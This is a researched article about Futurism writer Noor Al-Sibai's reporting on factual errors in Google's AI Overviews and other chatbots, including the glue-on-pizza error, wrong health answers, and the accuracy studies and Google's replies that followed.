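# Noor Al-Sibai on factual errors in Google's AI Overviews and other chatbots

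## Google's AI Overviews and the errors of May 2024

Noor Al-Sibai is a senior staff writer at Futurism, a technology news site that has often reported on false answers from consumer AI products, including Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of many search results. On the Futurism author page, Al-Sibai identifies as a "committed generalist" who often returns to spaceflight at NASA and private companies, AI's effects on media and society, and the drug industry, especially the spread of GLP-1 drugs such as Ozempic. Al-Sibai published a book, *Myspace Scene Queens*, in 2024 and, before joining Futurism, wrote for outlets including Media Matters, Truthdig, Raw Story and Bustle.

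Google had tested the summaries since May 2023 as Search Generative Experience (SGE), an experiment in its Search Labs program. On May 14, 2024, at its I/O conference, the company announced that it would release them to everyone in the United States as AI Overviews. Liz Reid, the new head of Google Search, expected them to reach hundreds of millions of people within about a week and more than a billion by the end of the year, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*.

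Within days, people were posting screenshots of answers that were plainly false. The most famous was that glue would stop cheese from sliding off a pizza. GZERO Media's *Google Search is making things up* lists a few more: that elephants have two feet, that a person should eat one rock a day, and that dogs have played in the National Football League.

### From query to summary

When a person types a question, Google's software first decides whether to show a summary. According to Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, a summary appears when the company's systems determine that generative AI "can be especially helpful". When they do, the search engine looks through its index of the web for the pages that best fit the question, much as it always has. Google then sends material from those pages to a customized version of Gemini, its family of large language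 models. Such models learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, which enables them to write answers and summaries. The model writes a short answer, and Google displays it above the ordinary results with links to web pages where the reader can check it.

Grounding means having a model base its answer on retrieved pages, usually through retrieval-augmented generation. Chirag Shah, a University of Washington professor who studies online search, told MIT Technology Review for *Why Google's AI Overviews gets things wrong* that it was highly likely AI Overviews works this way. Google would not confirm this to the magazine, but its own description is nearly the same. In *AI Overviews*, a Google blog post from the end of that month, Reid explained that the model works together with the core ranking systems and that Google built the summaries to show only information that top web results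 support.

Grounding is meant to stop a language model from making things up by giving it a relevant page to summarize. Without one, the model has only the statistics of its training text to draw on. But grounding doesn't guarantee that the page is true. The retrieval step looks for relevance, and as Shah put it, "Just because it's relevant doesn't mean it's right." The writing step then produces fluent prose from whatever it receives.

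An answer can go wrong in three ways. The model can make a claim that appears on none of the pages, which people usually call a hallucination. It can misstate what a correct page says. Or it can faithfully summarize a page that is wrong or was never meant seriously.

### Invented, garbled and faithfully repeated

A likely case of invention came from a reporter for the Associated Press (2024), who asked Google whether cats had been on the moon. The answer was yes: astronauts had played with them there, Neil Armstrong's "small step" was a cat's step, and Buzz Aldrin had taken cats along on Apollo 11. Reid's position was that AI Overviews generally don't make things up in the way other products built on language models do. That is hard to square with the cats, unless a joke page somewhere lay behind the answer, and the Associated Press reported none. (Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai,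 was less reassuring about hallucination in an interview that month, which Futurism covered in *CEO of Google Says It Has No Solution for Its AI*.)

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, got an answer that garbled its source. She asked Google how many Muslim presidents the United States had had, and it replied, "The United States has had one Muslim president, Barack Hussein Obama." Obama is not a Muslim; the claim is an old conspiracy theory. The answer linked to an academic book chapter titled "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?", which discussed the theory without endorsing it. Retrieval had worked fairly well, since the chapter's title closely matched the question. The error came afterwards, when the model turned the title's question into a statement. Mitchell told the Associated Press that the system was "not smart enough" to see that the citation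 didn't support the claim, and that Google should take the feature offline.

A similar but less dangerous error appeared in a search for presidents who had attended the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The summary said that Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, graduated in 2005. Morris (2024), in *Google's AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza*, traced the error to a page on the university's website that listed alumni who shared a name with a president. The page explained this, but the summary left the explanation out.

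The AI Overview that recommended glue on pizza followed its source too closely. In response to a search for "cheese not sticking to pizza", it sensibly suggested mixing cheese into the sauce, then proposed adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue". Frank Landymore, in *The Reason That Google's AI Suggests Using Glue on Pizza*, followed other internet users in tracing the wording to an 11-year-old Reddit comment, almost certainly a joke, in a thread called "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily." The thread was obviously relevant to the search, but it is less obvious why the AI Overview used the joke, which had eight upvotes, rather than the top comment, which contained the real answer (too much sauce).

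The advice to eat rocks had a similar history. It began as satire in The Onion, and the AI Overview cited a copy on the website of ResFrac, a geological software company, as The Journal (2024), an Irish news site, reported. By the time Google's system reached the text, it had lost The Onion's name, the most useful sign that it was a joke.

Landymore treated the glue answer as an example of a general problem, that companies train their models on as much scraped text as they can get, so the models absorb a lot of garbage and later repeat it. In February, Google had agreed to pay Reddit $60 million for the right to train on its users' posts, and 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* made much the same connection (the title includes the joker's username). But training probably wasn't the cause. If Shah is right about how the feature works, the search engine fetched the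 comment when the user asked, and the model could have repeated it without having trained on any Reddit posts. The difference matters because a company can stop its search engine from fetching a page far more easily than it can remove that page's influence from a trained model. Landymore's other complaint, that the summary removes most of a comment's context, holds up under either explanation. A person who adds the word "Reddit" to an ordinary search sees the comment in its thread, with its author's name and the replies around it, and can judge what it's worth.

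The kind of error also matters, because a filter against jokes and satire would have caught the glue and rocks answers but not Mitchell's example, which drew on a scholarly source.

### Google's response

In a statement that Morris printed on May 23, a Google spokesperson called the questions behind these errors "generally very uncommon queries" that "aren't representative of most people's experiences", and said the vast majority of AI Overviews provided high-quality information. By the next day, Google had expanded the statement to mention examples that were doctored or that it couldn't reproduce, and to promise "swift action" under its content policies. Landymore added this longer version to the glue article after publication.

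Some of this was fair. Reid later pointed out that practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and that some of the worst images, about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression, were fakes. The feature could also answer serious questions well. When the Associated Press asked it what to do about a snake bite, Robert Espinoza, a biologist at California State University, Northridge, found the answer "impressively thorough".

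Still, cheese sliding off a pizza is an ordinary kitchen problem. Google was also advertising that AI Overviews led people to ask longer and more complex questions, which are presumably rarer, and this weakens a defense that rests on rare queries. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press that people who are stressed or in a hurry tend to take the first answer they see, and that in an emergency a small error in an otherwise good answer is easy to miss.

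Meanwhile Google was removing individual answers. GZERO Media cited a report by The Verge that the company was doing so by hand, and The New York Times, in *Google rolls back AI search feature after flubs and flaws* (2024), noted that AI Overviews no longer appeared for some searches that had produced them. Removing individual answers doesn't prevent new errors, as Google more or less conceded when Reid wrote that the company doesn't simply "fix" queries one by one.

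Reid's post went up on Thursday, May 30, a date that follows from SiliconANGLE's *Google details AI Overviews changes designed to tackle inaccurate content* (2024). It gave three usual causes of bad answers: the system misinterprets the query, it misinterprets a nuance of language on a web page, or there isn't much good information to be had. For the last of these Reid used the term "data void" and the example of the rocks, a question so silly that hardly anyone except a satirist had written about it. The glue came under sarcastic or "troll-y" content from discussion forums. Reid said Google had made more than a dozen technical improvements and described a sample:

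- Google got better at detecting nonsensical queries, so that they would not bring up a summary, and cut back on satire and humor as source material.
- It limited the use of user-generated content, such as forum posts, in responses that could offer misleading advice.
- It added restrictions on when a summary appears, for queries where AI Overviews "were not proving to be as helpful".
- For news and health it already had what Reid called strong guardrails, among them the aim of showing no AI Overviews for hard news. For health it added further "triggering refinements", meaning changes to when a summary appears.

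The second item applies only to answers that could offer misleading advice, so its effect depends on how well the software recognizes such answers in advance. Google did not bar Reddit from AI Overviews, and Reid praised forums as a source of authentic, first-hand information. None of the four items is aimed directly at the Obama type of error. Reid acknowledged that such errors had occurred "in a small number of cases" and said that Google had dealt with them by improving its algorithms or removing responses.

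Reid also said that Google had found content policy violations on less than one in every 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. This figure counts answers that were harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules, not factual errors in general, so it would presumably leave out a harmless falsehood about elephants' feet. Reid added that in Google's tests AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the older boxes that quote a passage from a web page above the results. Reid gave no accuracy figure for either feature, so the comparison is reassuring only to readers who already considered the snippets accurate.

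Outside experts suggested further changes. Suzan Verberne, who works on natural language processing at Leiden University, told MIT Technology Review that Google could add a step that flags risky queries and declines to answer them. She also suggested instructing the model to assess the quality of a retrieved page before using it. Shah wanted the feature to be optional until it was out of testing.

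Google seems to have been cutting back on AI Overviews before the outcry over their errors. Android Authority's *Evidence suggests Google scaled back AI Overview search results* (2024) cited third-party data in which the share of queries with an AI Overview fell from 27% to 11%, with most of the drop coming before the bad answers became news.

### Who wrote what at Futurism

Several writers covered these errors for Futurism, so it is easy to credit the wrong one. Landymore wrote the glue article. According to a Futurism index page, Victor Tangermann wrote about Google's marketing for its new search, which included photography advice that would have ruined the film. Maggie Harrison Dupré wrote the articles on baby elephants and on African countries beginning with K.

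The K article dates from August 2023, before AI Overviews, and Mind Matters' *Google + AI Feature = Chaos* (2023) credits it to Maggie Harrison, evidently an earlier form of Harrison Dupré's byline. Futurism's *Google's Search AI Is Absolutely Horrible at Geography* (2023) opens with a featured snippet that wrongly claimed no African country begins with K. The snippet came from a page on a site called Emergent Mind that reproduced a conversation with ChatGPT. SGE, the test version of AI Overviews, paraphrased the false claim and added that the closest was Kenya, "which starts with a 'K' sound". Harrison Dupré then tried similar questions. A list of North American countries beginning with M included El Salvador, Greenland and the District of Columbia, although it linked to reputable sites such as that of the US Geological Survey. Other lists were correct, including one of European countries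 beginning with G. The article concluded that bad sources were only part of the problem and that SGE also failed to handle layered questions like these. Google replied that the feature was experimental and could make mistakes, which was a better excuse in 2023, when the feature was confined to Search Labs, than it would be a year later.

In its account of the Kenya error, the article calls Emergent Mind "sleazy", but *Emergent Mind in The Atlantic* (Mazur, 2023) reproduces a passage from The Atlantic that describes it as a site for teaching people about AI, including its flaws. If the page was there to display a chatbot's mistake, Google's systems treated an example of an error as fact, much as they later did with the chapter on Obama. This also makes Reid's later comparison with featured snippets a little awkward.

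The baby elephant error came after the launch, "over a year in" according to the article. In *Google's AI Overview Believes Baby Elephants Can Sit in the Palm*, Harrison Dupré described a summary that correctly gave the weight of newborn calves as 200 pounds or more, but illustrated them with an AI-generated picture of one in a human hand. An Etsy seller was offering the picture for $1.69 under the caption "adorable/impossible baby elephant". Harrison Dupré attributed the errors about the elephant, the rocks, the glue and Obama to a lack of nuance. That is true enough, but it groups errors that came from bad sources with misreadings of good ones.

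Reporters have continued to divide the coverage. In August 2026, *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice"* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) described racist answers about being alone with certain groups of people. In September, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covered an alleged $1.3 million romance fraud in which, according to the FBI, manipulated AI Overviews helped an Oregon man pass himself off as a professional football player.

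None of these articles is Al-Sibai's. Al-Sibai's closest article to the launch, "AI Search Engine Bungles Facts When Profiled by the New York Times," came three months earlier and was about Perplexity, a competing search engine that also answers questions using language models. The Times columnist Kevin Roose had reviewed Perplexity favorably. According to Best of AI's summary of the same title, dated February 3, 2024, he liked it for complex, open-ended searches but found that it struggled with simple factual ones, and he worried about what such engines might do to digital media. Al-Sibai's headline put the factual failures first. Al-Sibai had thus already reported Perplexity's errors when its chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, told the Associated Press that May that there were "a lot of unforced errors in the quality" of Google's AI Overviews.

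## Al-Sibai's article on health advice in AI Overviews

Ten months after launching AI Overviews, Google announced that it was expanding its use of AI in health searches. Chief health officer Karen DeSalvo was among the speakers at the company's annual health event, where it made the announcement on March 18, 2025 (Google, *The Check Up*, 2025). In *Google Says Its Error-Ridden "AI Overviews" Will Now Give Health Advice*, Al-Sibai argued that a product with a record of plain mistakes was taking on questions where a mistake can injure someone.

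### What Google announced

Al-Sibai was responding to Google's blog post *6 health AI updates we shared at The Check Up*, and attributed its claims to DeSalvo. According to the post, newer Gemini models were making AI Overviews on health topics more relevant and comprehensive, and the summaries would "continue to meet a high bar for clinical factuality". The post also described knowledge panels, the boxes of basic facts that Google shows for common illnesses such as flu. Google had used AI to expand "these types of overviews" to "thousands more health topics", and was adding countries and languages.

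The post also introduced "What People Suggest", which used AI to sort online discussions of a health problem into themes, with links to the originals. Google's example was a person with arthritis who wants to know how others with the condition exercise. Google said the feature was available on mobile devices in the United States, but Al-Sibai couldn't get it to appear in the Google app or a browser.

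Al-Sibai took the "thousands more health topics" to be topics for AI Overviews, as did BGR's *AI Overviews Will Show Even More Health Info In Google Search*. But the phrase follows a sentence about knowledge panels, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Health Overviews & Adds What People Suggest In Search* took it to refer to those panels, which seems the more natural reading. Google's use of the word "overviews" made the two easy to confuse. Al-Sibai added to the confusion by joining a phrase about Gemini from one paragraph to the "thousands more" in the next, so that both seemed to describe AI Overviews.

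The headline's "Will Now" is also misleading, because AI Overviews had been answering health questions since its launch, including one from the Associated Press about snake bites. People had already been reading these answers for ten months, which made the news smaller than the headline suggested but, if anything, added to the underlying worry.

### The argument and its tone

Al-Sibai doubted that AI Overviews could handle medicine when it had recommended glue on pizza, and also questioned whether Google had the staff for the job. According to the article, Google once had hundreds of employees working on health, but it closed its health division in 2021 and laid them off or moved them elsewhere.

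The article's tone is scornful throughout. The subheading attributes the new health advice to "the same crappy AI that told you to put glue on your pizza", and "crappy" returns in the picture caption and the first sentence. The article also calls AI Overviews "janky" and "cartoonishly bad", and Google's post "self-congratulatory". Few people read a corporate post about health updates, so the glue joke is a useful way to show them quickly why they might care. The scornful adjectives also counter Google's own, such as "best-in-class", with equally strong language.

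Al-Sibai says that AI Overviews regularly gives dangerous answers, but the article's scornful tone obscures the lack of any example of a wrong answer to a medical question. Its examples are the glue and a baby elephant in the palm of a hand, and the elephant is a weak example because the absurdity was in the picture, not the text. In March 2025, the claim about health was a reasonable prediction from errors on other subjects.

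Some of the supporting details are also weak. Al-Sibai wrote that AI Overviews had struggled with facts "in the nearly two years since its launch", which is correct only if one counts from the SGE test in May 2023. The correct figure would have supported the argument better, because a shorter interval strengthens a charge of haste.

Google's closure of its health division in 2021 does not show how many clinicians checked its search results in 2025. The company still had a chief health officer, and it would later cite a review by its own team of clinicians. Al-Sibai also quoted Rajiv Leventhal, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, who had told Bloomberg that no big technology company had succeeded in completely disrupting health care. His remark is about business ambitions and has little bearing on whether a search summary is true. The concerns about quality that Al-Sibai took from the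 same Bloomberg report, which drew on dozens of experts, are more relevant. However, the article's wording mistakenly reverses their meaning, describing the experts as "concerned that Google's AI will give accurate and high-quality healthcare information".

### The 60 percent figure

The article's only accuracy figure is wrong. Al-Sibai wrote that researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism had found that the Gemini chatbot "got basic questions wrong an astounding 60 percent of the time". The study, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, tested eight AI search tools, and its figure of more than 60% is the combined result for all eight. An unsigned copy of Futurism's separate article on the study reported the figure correctly.

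The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They gave every excerpt to each tool, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They graded the answers by hand on whether the tool had found the right article, publisher and address. Perplexity answered 37% of its queries incorrectly, and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, answered 94% incorrectly.

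Gemini gave a completely correct answer just once in 200 attempts, although half the publishers allowed its crawler, the program that collects web pages, to visit their sites. More than half of its responses cited made-up or broken web addresses. Not all of the other 199 responses were false answers, because Gemini declined some questions that seemed to involve politics. Still, Al-Sibai could have criticized Gemini more harshly by citing the right result.

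The test covered the Gemini chatbot, not AI Overviews. The researchers deliberately used excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. AI Overviews draws on the same search engine, so it would probably have started the task with the right page, which the chatbot evidently did not. The task was also unusual. Identifying the source of a quotation is a good test of whether a tool cites news accurately, but it reveals little about whether the tool can explain a blood test. The researchers noted that their design may not reflect typical use and that they ran each query only once.

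Another test from February 2025 was closer to Al-Sibai's subject. A team led by a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked five chatbots, including Gemini, about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. About half of the answers were poor, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. That test did not cover AI Overviews either.

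### Advice from amateurs

The feature "What People Suggest" troubled Al-Sibai most. After publication, Al-Sibai added a reply from Google that addressed only that feature. A spokesperson said that people value hearing from others with similar health questions, that the feature had gone through "rigorous testing and clinical evaluations by licensed medical practitioners", and that it appeared "alongside authoritative health content on Search".

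This was more specific than most of what Google had said in May 2024, but Google didn't say how many practitioners took part, what they reviewed, or how many bad summaries they would accept. They may have reviewed the design or a sample of finished summaries, but either way the software would later write summaries that no clinician had seen. Placing a reliable page next to a bad suggestion doesn't correct the suggestion, and might even make it seem more credible.

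The reply also did not address Al-Sibai's broader question about how Google planned to verify that its AI gave accurate and safe health answers. For AI Overviews, the article could only cite an earlier statement that for some questions there "may not be a lot of high-quality web content available". Reid had given the same "data void" explanation for the answer about rocks. It is less reassuring in medicine, where someone with a rare disease may find little good material and has strong reason to believe the summary.

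"What People Suggest" fits awkwardly with the fixes of May 2024, when Google said it would limit user-generated content in responses that could offer misleading advice. Health is the most obvious area for such advice, and the feature consisted entirely of user-generated content about health. In Google's defense, the May 2024 fix applied to AI Overviews, which had presented the glue joke as Google's own answer rather than a stranger's comment. The name "What People Suggest" told users that the advice came from other people. Patients also know things that doctors often don't, such as which exercises are bearable with sore joints.

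So Google probably did what it literally promised. But sorting comments into themes removes much of what helps a reader judge them, including replies from people warning that a remedy is dangerous. Landymore had made the same complaint about the glue.

### The Guardian's examples

Al-Sibai's article included no medical errors, but other writers soon reported some. In *Invisible prescribers*, a November 2025 post on a BMJ blog, van Kolfschooten and Gross described an AI Overview that gave instructions for cleaning teeth with coconut oil, a practice that dental science doesn't support. They argued that people lose the useful habit of comparing sources in a list of links, such as a hospital's page, a forum and a wellness blog, when AI Overviews gives them a single confident answer. Users also can't permanently turn the feature off.

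The Guardian published a larger set of examples in January 2026. Its reporters ran health searches and showed the resulting AI Overviews to charities, medical experts and patient groups, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian*, a news item on the investigation. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said it could leave a patient too unwell to have treatment. Another summary listed the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, but it screens for cervical cancer, so a clear result could falsely reassure a woman with symptoms of vaginal cancer. Stephen Buckley of the mental health charity Mind found "very dangerous advice" in some summaries on psychosis and eating disorders.

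When asked for the normal range for liver blood tests, AI Overviews gave what the newspaper called "masses of numbers, little context", and didn't account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Even if every number were correct, such an answer could lead someone with serious liver disease to think nothing was wrong. Checking each sentence against its source wouldn't necessarily catch this.

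Tangermann, not Al-Sibai, wrote Futurism's article on this subject, *Google's AI Overviews Caught Giving Dangerous "Health" Advice*. Tangermann reported that when asked whether people should trust it on health, AI Overviews cited the Guardian's investigation.

Google disputed the findings. It told the Guardian that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", that the summaries linked to reputable sources, and that their accuracy was "on a par" with featured snippets, the same comparison Reid had made in 2024. A spokesperson told Gizmodo, in *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026), that the company's clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". The careful wording suggests that in other instances it was inaccurate.

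Google defended its answer on pancreatic cancer. In a reply to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*, it said that the answer cited Johns Hopkins University, among others, that the right advice on fat depends on the patient, and that the summary distinguished between types of fatty food. This may describe the full answer fairly, and the Guardian's critics might have seen only part of it. But citing a respectable source doesn't guarantee that the linked page supports the claim. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reported on a study in which one claim in nine lacked such support.

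### Withdrawals and disclaimers

By Sunday, January 11, Google had removed the AI Overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. Gizmodo confirmed two days later that neither search produced one. Tom's Guide found that the search on vaginal cancer still brought up a summary, but it now correctly explained what a pap test is for.

Google at first removed the summaries only for particular wordings of the liver searches. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust pointed out that a slight rewording, "lft reference range", still produced one, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Storyboard18 reported that the reworded searches also stopped producing summaries within hours of the Guardian's report, although Google still offered to answer the same questions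 in AI Mode, its chatbot-like version of search. This looks much like fixing queries one by one, which Reid had said Google doesn't simply do.

The Guardian then looked into Google's assurance that AI Overviews tells people when to seek expert advice. Gregory reported in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that no such disclaimer appeared when users first saw medical advice. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies how people interact with AI, told the newspaper that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust" and that users may misjudge their own symptoms or leave out important details.

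A survey and a study that Tangermann cited provide some evidence of this automatic trust. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania published the survey in April 2025. Almost 80% of the adults in it thought they would probably search online for symptoms and conditions, and close to two-thirds of that group considered AI-generated results at least somewhat reliable. In the MIT study, participants rated inaccurate AI answers as valid and trustworthy, and many were inclined to follow harmful advice.

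### The end of "What People Suggest"

Google had dropped "What People Suggest" by March 18, 2026, exactly a year after announcing it. eWeek's *Google Kills AI Health Feature After Safety Backlash* (2026) reports that the company told the Guardian the removal was part of a broader simplification of the results page and had nothing to do with quality or safety. Android Authority's *Google is finally killing its search tool* describes that explanation as "a little too convenient".

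Google had announced such a simplification two months before the Guardian's investigation, in *Here's an update on our efforts to simplify the search results page* (2025). The post said Google was phasing out features that people rarely used and that added little value. It doesn't name "What People Suggest", so it confirms that the program existed but not that the feature was part of it. Low use is plausible, since Al-Sibai couldn't find the tool. Bad publicity may also have made the decision easier.

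Either way, the feature's end doesn't prove Al-Sibai right about it. Like Al-Sibai, eWeek and Android Authority objected to the idea of the feature, and neither gave an example of harmful advice it had passed on.

### Did Google move too fast?

The evidence on AI Overviews itself is stronger. The pap test answer was plainly wrong, and the liver question was one that any patient with a lab report might type. Google's own checks let both answers through, and the company changed them only after a newspaper had shown them to experts. Google also kept showing AI Overviews for medical searches while it worked on the problem. Search Engine Journal cited an analysis of 146 million results pages by Ahrefs, a company that makes search marketing tools. It covered medical queries in Google's "Your Money or Your Life" category, which is for subjects where bad information can do serious harm. Of these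 queries, 44.1% brought up an AI Overview, more than double the rate for all queries.

Problems have continued since then. Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* that the nonprofit Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 searches from children's accounts and rated AI Overviews and AI Mode an "Unacceptable Risk" for children, in part because they mishandled questions from people in a mental health crisis. Google rejected the nonprofit's claims. In France, where AI Overviews arrived in July 2026, Mendès France found in *On fait tous confiance aux aperçus IA de Google* that all 24 summaries examined recommended a book on Lyme disease by Christian Perronne without any warning. Perronne's hospital group removed him as a department head in 2020 over public remarks, and 24 medical societies reject the theory of chronic Lyme disease that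 he defends. A well-known book is relevant to a search for books on Lyme disease, so this may be another case of relevance being mistaken for reliability.

These reports don't show how often AI Overviews give wrong health answers in general. The Guardian's examples were ones that experts had objected to, and a handful of bad answers is compatible with Google's claim that the vast majority are accurate. The reports also don't identify a patient whom an AI Overview harmed, but hardly anyone is in a position to notice such harm. Menczer (2026) argued in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance causes harm, no record of it exists outside the platform, users have no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences.

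Al-Sibai's prediction that AI Overviews would give bad medical advice was therefore correct, even though the article offered poor evidence for it. Whether Google was hasty depends on what it knew before release, and it has not published the evaluations that would show this. The later errors also suggest that haste is only part of the explanation, because by January 2026 AI Overviews had been public for 20 months and Google had had time to check its answers about a routine blood test.

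## How often AI Overviews and chatbots are wrong, and why

In September 2025 Al-Sibai wrote about chatbots from two of Google's competitors. The day after the right-wing influencer Charlie Kirk was fatally shot in Utah, Futurism reported that Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, had told users Kirk was fine. (Futurism's index page *Hallucinations* credits the article to Al-Sibai.) When a user asked whether Kirk could have survived, Grok answered, "Yes, he survives this one easily." Another user objected that the bullet had hit Kirk in the neck, and Grok replied that the video was a meme with edited effects. It later acknowledged that he was dead, but by the next morning it was again saying he was alive.

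Grok also repeated a lie that a 77-year-old Canadian man was the killer, which came from an account impersonating a Fox television affiliate in Reno, but it seems to have invented the claim that Kirk survived. Al-Sibai concluded that even the best chatbots still make things up and struggle with conflicting claims during breaking news. The evidence is better than in the article on health advice, because Al-Sibai quoted the false replies, and those about Kirk's survival were still up on X when Futurism published them.

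Al-Sibai's other article, *GPT-5 Is Making Huge Factual Errors, Users Say*, is weaker. Published a month after OpenAI released GPT-5, it describes a Reddit user who complained of wrong answers on basic facts "over half the time". Some of these answers gave figures for gross domestic product (GDP) that were about double the real value. GPT-5 put Poland's GDP at more than $2 trillion, while the International Monetary Fund's figure was about $979 billion. Al-Sibai guessed that the model had picked up the Polish president's boasts of a $1 trillion economy, but that wouldn't explain a number twice as large. Poland's GDP is roughly $2 trillion when adjusted for local prices, so GPT-5 may have given the adjusted figure in place of the unadjusted one.

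Al-Sibai's other examples were mostly pictures. Gary Smith, an AI skeptic at the Walter Bradley Center, had asked GPT-5 for a picture of a possum with its body parts labeled, and it put the nose label on a leg. Al-Sibai asked for a labeled posse and got six cowboys with captions such as "harn" and "hag". Labeling a drawing is a different skill from stating a fact, however. Al-Sibai advised fact-checking anything a chatbot produces or doing the research without one, which is sensible at almost any error rate. One person's complaint and a few mislabeled pictures can't show what that rate is. Measuring it requires a fixed set of questions with known answers.

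### The Oumi test

The New York Times commissioned such a test of AI Overviews from Oumi, an AI startup. The Times's report, reprinted in The Star as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), came out in April 2026. The test used the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, a set that OpenAI built to measure factual accuracy. Ortiz's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* explains that human trainers wrote questions with a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. They kept only questions that had drawn a false answer from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, two older OpenAI models.

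Oumi put these questions to Google through an automated browser in October 2025 and again in February 2026. When an AI Overview appeared, the software expanded it, took a screenshot and converted the image to text. If none appeared, it retried several times. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged whether the summary contained the right answer (one passage of Oumi's account refers to GPT-4 instead). Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, compared each sentence with the passages the summary cited. People checked small samples of these judgments, including one of just 25 summaries.

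The answers were right 85% of the time in October, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91% in February, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Based on these figures, the share of summaries that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% (85% times 63%) to about 40% (91% times 44%), close to the 39% that Oumi reports for Gemini 3.

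"Fully supported" is a strict standard because a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary fail. Of the individual claims, 67% were supported. The accuracy standard is more lenient because it covers only the answer to the question, not any other facts in the summary.

Two examples in The Star's text show how these errors can happen. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, AI Overviews answered 1987, but the museum opened on May 11, 1986. Of the three linked pages, a Facebook post by Marley's daughter didn't give the opening date, a travel blog was vague, and Wikipedia gave both years. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, AI Overviews answered that there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the hall's own site, which lists him. Better sources might have prevented the Marley error, but AI Overviews already had a reliable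 source for Ma's induction.

### Google's objections

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes". One is that SimpleQA's answer key contains mistakes. Google prefers its own corrected version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. Three points would be a third of a 9% error rate.

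Google also objected that one AI was grading another. This matters less for the accuracy figures than for those on links, because a modern model can easily tell whether a summary contains a known date, but judging whether a page supports a sentence is harder. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, compared an earlier, public version of HallOumi with human coders on 100 statements. The software and the coders agreed on 81, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements the coders found support that the software had missed. If HallOumi++ has the same tendency, the links are somewhat better than Oumi's figures suggest. Oumi also had to assume that Gemini had read only the cited passages, since Google doesn't disclose what else the model receives.

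Google's remaining objection, that people don't search for such things, is the strongest. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz it was "somewhat valid". OpenAI selected these questions because models had failed on them, so errors on everyday searches for simple facts should be rarer. Sap added that outsiders have to run such tests to avoid conflicts of interest. Google could settle much of the argument by publishing accuracy figures for a sample of real searches. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, says it has published no comprehensive, independently verified figures.

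### Other questions, other rates

Two academic teams have since tested different questions. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitted 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, which partly addresses Google's complaint about realism. They split the summaries into 98,020 claims and checked each against the cited pages. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the text the software could retrieve from them did not address another 7.0%. A claim that its source doesn't support may still be true, so these aren't error rates in Oumi's sense.

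The cited websites were on average more credible than the others on the first page of results, but claims with more credible sources were not much more faithful to them.

AI Overviews did much worse on health questions. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues tested them on 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians listed what a good answer to each question should and shouldn't contain. AI Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. A summary loses points for leaving out a required statement as well as for getting one wrong, so the accuracy score doesn't mean that nearly half the answers were false. More worryingly, where the physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the summaries made one.

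The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the statements that cited them. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the AI Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake that was in none of its sources. The questions were a harder test than most health searches because they were long, with a median of 31 words, and some came from conversations with several turns. But Google has advertised the feature for this sort of long, detailed question. The summaries had no citations more often on high-risk questions (17.6%) than on low-risk ones (6.4%).

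No single error rate can describe AI Overviews. *New sources of inaccuracy* similarly reports that even the best AI tools produce some false information, and that the amount varies greatly by topic. It cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references when asked about well-established science.

### Wrong answers per hour

The Times extrapolated its 9% error rate to "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. Five trillion a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. The calculation assumes that every search brings up an AI Overview and that AI Overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA questions.

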